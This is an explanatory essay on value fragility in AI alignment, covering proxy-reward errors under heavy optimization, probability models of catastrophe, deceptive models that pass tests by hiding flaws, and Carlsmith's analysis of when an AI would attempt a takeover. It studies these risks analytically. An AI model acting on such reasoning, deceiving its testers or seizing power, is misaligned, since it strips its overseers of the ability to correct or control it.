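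Gui and colleagues also worked out how the type of error affects the result of a very large search, assuming that true reward has upper and lower limits.

| Errors in the proxy | Result as the search grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Follow a bell curve of the same width for every answer | Approaches the best possible |
| Have somewhat fatter tails (a Laplace distribution) | Levels off above the average |
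| Are occasionally enormous | Returns to the average |
| Follow a bell curve that is widest for bad answers | Can end below the average |

If nearly all outcomes are worthless, returning to the average means losing almost everything. So under unlimited search, the share of fatal proxies depends on how many have errors of the last two types. A test with a limited search may not distinguish fatal proxies from the rest. In simulations, one proxy with occasionally enormous errors was still improving at 512 samples, the maximum tested, although the theory implies that it must eventually decline.

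Greater capability could also lower the share of bad near misses. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies held up better under optimization, and Wang and colleagues found that more data reduced the unsupported gain. A more capable AI system might therefore learn a goal with fewer serious errors, but also search more thoroughly for those that remain. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

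They also don't cover an agent whose actions create unfamiliar situations, as happened with the snake reward, or one that interferes with the people and systems that evaluate it. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak for that kind of manipulation.

Researchers could still get a much better estimate with existing methods. They could train 100 reward models on separate samples of preference data, then use each one to train a language model with little or no penalty for changing its behaviour. As a control, they could train other language models on the true reward. If none of the 100 reward models lost nearly everything, researchers could be 95% confident that the share was below about 3% for that training process and amount of optimization.

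## Matching the reading to the argument for catastrophe

People use value fragility to argue for at least four different conclusions about AI: that no test can guarantee safety, that catastrophe is likely, that some process favours the worst goals, and that an AI would try to seize power. Each argument requires the fragility claim to establish something different, though the basic version of the argument about power doesn't need the claim at all.

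### No guarantee of safety

This argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers release a powerful agent if its goal passes a test of closeness to human values.
2. At least one goal that passes the test would lose almost everything if such an agent pursued it.
3. So passing the test doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

Premise 2 is the existential reading (some near-miss goals lose nearly everything), with "near miss" defined as any goal that passes the test. The theorems about disagreement rates and thin spikes prove this premise for some tests, and the conclusion follows without assuming a distribution over goals.

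The conclusion is modest, though. Cross and colleagues compare alignment tests to medical students' exams. No exam can prove that a doctor will never poison a patient, but hospitals hire doctors who pass, because poisoners are rare and each can do only limited harm. Concluding that researchers shouldn't release the agent requires another premise, such as "nobody should release a powerful agent without proof that it is safe".

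That premise is very demanding. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk has to know whether the actual risk is above or below that figure, which means estimating the share of near-miss goals that are fatal. The stakes can make even a small share unacceptable, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. But that argument depends on the chance being 1 in 1,000, and the existence of one fatal goal doesn't establish that probability.

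Cross and colleagues write that their thin-spike theorem suggests it is "effectively impossible" to build aligned AI systems safely, then point out that not all proxies are catastrophic. Their claim of impossibility is right only if "safely" means with a guarantee from this kind of test.

### Wentworth and Shah on verification

Wentworth defended something close to the extra premise in his exchange with Shah. He said he generally treats anything people can't guarantee or verify as "completely useless for AI safety", and that building something and just hoping it happened to be safe would simply be called "AI". Shah replied that he was making a prediction and thought Grace was too. He said such predictions mattered for deciding what to work on, even if some people didn't count them as safety research.

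Another participant objected that the point of safety research is to save the world, and that verification is only one means of doing so. Wentworth answered with the example of an engineer who has to make sure that the world's largest bridge won't fall down. An assistant has studied millions of existing bridges and reports that a scaled-up standard design will probably stand. Wentworth said he still wouldn't go ahead without simulations, because it's too uncertain whether the pattern from existing bridges applies to a record-breaking one.

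Some invented numbers show why this point is serious. Suppose the assistant's data imply a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse, but there is a 10% chance that the data are a bad guide to a bridge this large, and in that case the chance of collapse is 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the data are a bad guide. A simulation that removed this doubt would lower the estimated risk about 50-fold, to 1 in 1,000. But the engineer would still be using the simulation to improve a prediction, so the example also fits Shah's view.

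Wentworth also narrowed the disagreement by conceding that he didn't need "proof-level guarantees for everything", and that reasoning from strong enough priors would be acceptable. If so, a contrived example of a fatal goal isn't enough to reject a test, because researchers might have strong reasons to believe that training would never produce that goal. His objection then depends on nobody having such reasons for human values, which people don't know how to define precisely.

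Shah wondered whether Wentworth was predicting that unverified systems would almost certainly lead to doom, and said that if so, he would want to hear the reasons. Wentworth didn't give any. He said he mostly avoided conversations about timelines and priorities, and had read Grace as asking why safety researchers were interested in fragility. Shah conceded that if someone froze an agent's learned picture of human values and then greatly increased its abilities, the result was "reasonably likely to go badly". He was more hopeful about real systems because he expected them to keep learning.

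### Probable catastrophe

An argument that disaster is likely needs more premises:

1. Someone will probably build an agent powerful enough to determine the future, and nobody will be able to correct it.
2. Its goal will probably be a near miss.
3. A large share of the near misses that training would produce lose almost everything.
4. So there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.

How large the share has to be depends on what people mean by "substantial". Suppose premise 1 has a 50% chance of being true, and premise 2 has an 80% chance if premise 1 is true. The chance of a catastrophe from a near miss is then 12% if 30% of near misses are fatal, and 38% if 95% are. Most people would consider a 12% chance of losing nearly everything a reason for great caution, so the sizeable-share reading is enough to support an argument for caution.

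With these numbers, the chance of catastrophe would be only 40% even if every near miss were fatal. Someone who argues that catastrophe is more likely than not must be more confident that an uncorrectable agent will arrive, or must also count goals that aren't near misses.

Carlsmith thinks that people often use fragility to fill a gap at this stage of the argument. People start from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and conclude that it will probably have a bad one. But he points out that people can learn to aim guns even though guns can shoot at many different targets. Aiming would be much harder if nearly all targets close to the right one were disastrous, so it matters what share of them are.

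Yudkowsky makes a prediction of this kind in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He considers it lethal that developers will have to succeed on the "first critical try", without a textbook from the future that tells them which simple methods really work. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he discusses would be impossible to solve given 100 years. His prediction can't be refuted by a few harmless near misses or established by an existence theorem.

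### From "more than one" fatal blow to a probability

Turning Yudkowsky's "more than one" into a probability requires estimating how many critical values there are and how often training would miss each one.

Call the number of critical values k, and suppose that missing any of them loses almost everything. If training misses each one independently with probability q, it captures any particular one with probability 1 − q and all of them with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of disaster is therefore:

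> 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Chance of missing each value, q | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 99% |

All three columns are consistent with "more than one". With q at 5%, two critical values give a risk that would justify caution, ten lead to disaster in a sizeable share of cases, and a hundred make disaster almost certain. The risk first exceeds 95% at 59 critical values.

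How to read the last column also depends on how close a goal must be to count as a near miss. If training misses each of 100 critical values 5% of the time, the average goal lacks five of them, and about 96% of goals lack at least two. Someone who thinks a near miss can lack at most one critical value would say that most of these goals aren't near misses, so the 99% figure wouldn't support the almost-all reading, though it would still be very bad news about training.

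### Are the misses independent?

The formula assumes that missing one value doesn't affect the chance of missing another. The next table keeps the average chance of missing each value at 5% and changes only how the misses are related.

| How the misses are related | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misses all of the values or none | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One project in ten is careless | 8% | 19% | 67% |
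| Independent | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| Misses overlap as little as possible | 10% | 50% | 100% |

In the row about careless projects, one project in ten misses each value 41% of the time, and the others miss each value 1% of the time. Within each project, the misses are independent. The overall risk is lower than with full independence because many of the misses occur in the same few bad projects.

We have some reason to expect misses to occur together. A system that learns a general idea of what people care about may get friendship, fairness and novelty all right or all wrong for the same reason. Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers about unrelated subjects, which suggests that one mistake can affect many kinds of behaviour at once.

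A remark by Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, suggests a different kind of dependence. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a company has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps 100 constraints, and that a change meant to improve one, such as safety, has random, unanticipated effects on others. His constraints were product requirements, but if human values behave similarly, repairing one could damage another, and developers couldn't reduce each risk separately. These side effects might increase or reduce the overlap between misses, so the remark is a reason to doubt that misses are independent, but it doesn't show which row of the table is closest to reality.

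In the same interview with Wiblin, Shah said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's.

### Which values count, and how often training misses them

A long list of things people value may greatly overstate k. A reader of the essay *On the fragility of values* pointed out that people have hundreds of instrumental values, which are things wanted because they lead to something else, and thought autonomy might be one of them. An agent without a separate preference for an instrumental value might produce it anyway, just as the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximize it.

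This works only if the missing value helps the agent achieve something it does want. Otherwise, the agent may use up anything its goal leaves out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes shows. For example, an agent that wanted people to have real friendships might need to leave them some autonomy, while one that wanted only their happiness might not.

*On the fragility of values* also considers an agent that maximizes U + W, where U is everything people value and W is something extra that can vary by at most one unit. The agent never gives up more than one unit of U, because it couldn't gain enough W to make up for the loss. If one unit is a trivial amount of human value, the agent will create a good world. The essay concludes that values are fragile in their initial definition but reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full. So the formula shouldn't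 count an additional desire as a missed value if the desire is weak enough.

The chance of missing a value also depends on whether anyone checks for mistakes. One critic of the fragility claim compared two ways of copying a 12-digit telephone number. A person who memorizes all the digits before writing them down will often get one wrong, but a person who writes each digit as they hear it and asks for corrections usually won't. If each round of checking caught half of the remaining misses, seven rounds would reduce q from 5% to about 0.04%. With 100 critical values, the risk of missing at least one would fall from 99% to about 4%. This assumes that people can recognize a missing value and that the agent lets them restore it.

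Carlsmith has argued more recently that the usual fragility argument assumes that correction fails. In that argument, an agent will rule the universe, and the question is whether anybody could specify a goal good enough for that. He would rather build AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways and let people retrain them or shut them down. He says he knows of no comparable argument that such systems need exactly the right motives to remain correctable. Someone with a slightly unusual idea of honesty, for example, might still be safe to deal with.

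He also describes how this hope could fail. An AI that wants some long-term result but refuses forbidden actions may search for a plan that is almost the same as a forbidden one but isn't classified as forbidden by the AI. People would then need to know what share of slightly wrong rules against seizing power fail under this kind of search. The evidence about slightly wrong values doesn't show this.

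### When the goal isn't a near miss

One can also argue for catastrophe by rejecting premise 2 and claiming that training will miss human values by a wide margin. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that trained minds will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". It compares them to humans. Natural selection favoured people who ate in ways that helped them reproduce, but people ended up wanting tasty food, with odd preferences such as liking ice cream frozen rather than melted.

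In the earlier example, premise 2 left a 20% chance that the powerful agent's goal wasn't a near miss. If all goals that weren't near misses were distant and fatal, they would add 10 percentage points to the total risk, regardless of what share of near misses were fatal.

Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness that natural selection could have turned into a motive. Language models learn human concepts of good and bad from human writing before developers train them to be assistants, so those concepts are at least available for training to turn into motives. He still finds it plausible that the resulting motives will be strange. Neither argument shows how far a trained goal will be from human values.

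### Selection for bad departures

Fatal near misses could be rare and still be the ones that matter if something favours them:

1. At least one near miss that training could produce loses almost everything.
2. Some process makes fatal near misses much more likely to gain control than harmless ones.
3. This advantage is large enough to make up for their rarity.
4. So a fatal near miss will probably end up in control.

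Premise 1 is the existential reading, provided that the fatal goals have a positive chance of arising. Premises 2 and 3 need their own evidence. If a share s of near misses are fatal at first, and each fatal one is w times as likely to gain control as a harmless one, the share of fatal goals among those in control is:

> ws / (ws + 1 − s)

| Fatal share at first | w = 10 | w = 1,000 | w = 100,000 |
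|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9% |

An agent's own search for the highest-scoring state doesn't count as this kind of process. The search can find the one place where a goal goes wrong, but that is already why the goal is fatal. Counting the search again in w would use the same fact twice.

Testing could be such a process if some fatal goals lead agents to hide their flaws. Suppose 1 in 1,000 systems is fatal and passes each test 99% of the time by deceiving the testers. The others are harmless but clumsy, and pass each test half the time. If developers keep only systems that pass ten independent tests, 48% of the survivors are fatal. But only about 1 system in 530 would pass all ten tests, so developers would probably notice something odd. With two tests, the fatal share would be only about 0.4%.

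Competition may also favour agents that want unlimited resources, since they may work harder to obtain them than agents content with a few, and so gain more influence. Carlsmith notes that something similar could happen within a single agent. If most of its desires are easy to satisfy but one is not, that one will eventually determine how the agent uses most of its resources. He adds that expecting an AI to have any such desire is a further assumption. For catastrophe to follow, the process must also favour goals that are bad for people, but an agent that wanted unlimited human flourishing would have the same advantage.

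### Hubinger on deceptive models

Deception can also mean that the agent's goal isn't a near miss at all. The reader who warned Grace about deceptive AI, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, said its goal could be "totally off, not just slightly wrong". A model that has a long-term goal and understands that it is in training can behave well to protect that goal. An agent that wanted paperclips and one that wanted something close to human flourishing could then behave identically, so training wouldn't favour either goal.

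In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that this kind of deception is the default outcome and said he thought most existential risk from AI comes from it. At least one critic has put the probability below 1%. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger can expect catastrophe without accepting any reading of the near-miss claim, because the goals that cause it may be nowhere near human values.

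His later assessment is more mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that most current large language models are "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. He finds it a close choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. If he is right about that model, it may be an example of a near miss that is about as safe as a person. As the title indicates, he doesn't expect this to settle the matter for more capable systems.

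### What a takeover argument needs

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith distinguishes three questions that fragility might help answer. What would a superintelligence do with the world after taking it over? Would it want to take over if doing so were extremely easy? Would it want to take over if success were uncertain?

Yudkowsky's original essay is mostly relevant to what happens after a takeover. The basic argument for expecting a takeover in the easy case goes roughly as follows:

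1. The AI cares about some long-term consequences that more power would help it bring about.
2. It can take over by so many methods that it is almost certain to succeed, and at least one of them is acceptable to it.
3. It expects to get at least slightly more of what it wants by taking over than from the best peaceful alternative.
4. So it has a reason to take over.

None of these premises is about near misses. Carlsmith points out that the AI might already get 99% of what it wants from a world that humans control, and still take over for the last 1%. The argument could even apply to a very virtuous AI, unless that AI objects to taking power as such. Yudkowsky has described an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and optimizes the galaxies without letting anyone stop it, which would be a benevolent kind of takeover. Fragility becomes relevant when someone claims that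 a takeover would be bad for people, and the share of fatal goals then matters just as it does in the argument for probable catastrophe.

When success is uncertain, Carlsmith says, the AI's incentives depend on five things: how much it likes the best peaceful alternative (B), how much it would like the world after a successful takeover (T), how bad it finds a failed attempt (F), its chance of success (p), and how much it dislikes the things it would have to do along the way (c). A simple way to combine them is to say that the AI has a reason to try if:

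> p·T + (1 − p)·F − c > B

If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and it has no objection to the methods, the smallest chance of success that would tempt it is:

| Value to the AI of a human-run future | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 53% |

Fragility can matter here because it may make a human-run future nearly worthless to the AI. An agent that wants paperclips would see little value in human flourishing, just as people see little value in a universe of paperclips. If slightly different values diverge this much, even an AI with a near-miss goal might gamble on a small chance of taking control. Carlsmith thinks this idea contributes to a common picture of humans and AI systems as enemies fighting over the future.

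But the argument about uncertain takeovers requires a different fragility claim, that g(x_f) is low, meaning that the AI would hate the state people like best. The usual claim is that f(x_g) is low, meaning that people would hate the AI's favourite state. Either can be true without the other. The railway agent that overrates a crash still rates the humans' favourite state at 0.9, so if failure is worth 0, it wouldn't risk a takeover with less than a 90% chance of success. The thin-spike agent rates the humans' best dial position at 0.95. Each would bring about the worst possible outcome if it had complete control, but neither has much reason to try to seize it.

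By contrast, the railway agent with two errors rates the humans' perfect outcome at 0 and a crash at 1, so almost any chance of success would tempt it to gamble. An existence theorem about what people lose therefore doesn't establish how many AI systems would gamble. To estimate that, we would need to know what share of trained goals rate a human-run future poorly.

Carlsmith lists several things that could make a gamble less attractive to an AI. It might have only short-term goals, such as completing its task, or it might object to taking power by force. A tiny amount of resources might satisfy most of its desires. It might need help from many other AI systems and have to share the gains with them. If ten systems each received a tenth of what they wanted, an AI that valued a human-run future at 0.05 would need a 50% chance of success instead of 5%.

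People could also make the peaceful alternative better. Carlsmith suggests institutions and credible commitments that give AI systems some of what they want. If this raised the value of a human-run future from 0.05 to 0.6 for an AI acting alone, the AI would need a 60% chance of success. The AI would have to believe the commitments, because if it expected people to break them, it would still value a human-run future at 0.05.

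### Several competing agents

Carlsmith says he hasn't yet seen a strong argument for the common view that value fragility is less worrying if power is divided among many agents. He asks how someone should feel about a future in which all power is divided among many agents, each with values slightly different from that person's.

Carlsmith considers two reasons to think the future would still be bad. The agents might make so many bargains that they act as a single agent with one combined goal. Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably do this. Or the agents might divide the universe, with each optimizing its own part. If one fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the variety doesn't help anyone who values none of these things. He thinks both predictions need evidence about how such agents would behave.

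The example of office supplies assumes that every agent's goal is worthless to people. Suppose instead that 40% of near misses are fatal and that the others each preserve nearly all value. Under a single ruler, people then have a 40% chance of losing almost everything. If 100 agents with independently drawn goals divide the universe equally and leave one another alone, people can expect to keep about 60% of the value, and there is almost no chance that all 100 goals are fatal. Division is therefore useful insurance under the sizeable-share reading. It is nearly useless under the almost-all reading, because if 99% of near misses are fatal, it saves only about 1% of the value on average.

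This benefit disappears if the agents don't leave one another alone. If any fatal agent could destroy everyone else's part, 100 agents with a 40% chance each of being fatal would make disaster practically certain. The benefit also shrinks if the agents learned their goals from the same data and share the same mistake, because 100 agents with the same error are no safer than one. It also depends on value adding up across the parts, so that a paradise in one part still counts when another contains only paperclips.

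Carlsmith also considers whether competition would keep agents from optimizing as intensely. He can't find a convincing example, since an agent that faces rivals can still choose the best option available to it. A reader of his essay suggested that safety could instead come from agents valuing one another's autonomy and wanting others to control their own parts of the future. The reader thought such values wouldn't be fragile in the usual way, but it was unclear whether this respect for autonomy would survive if the agents reflected on their values and changed them.
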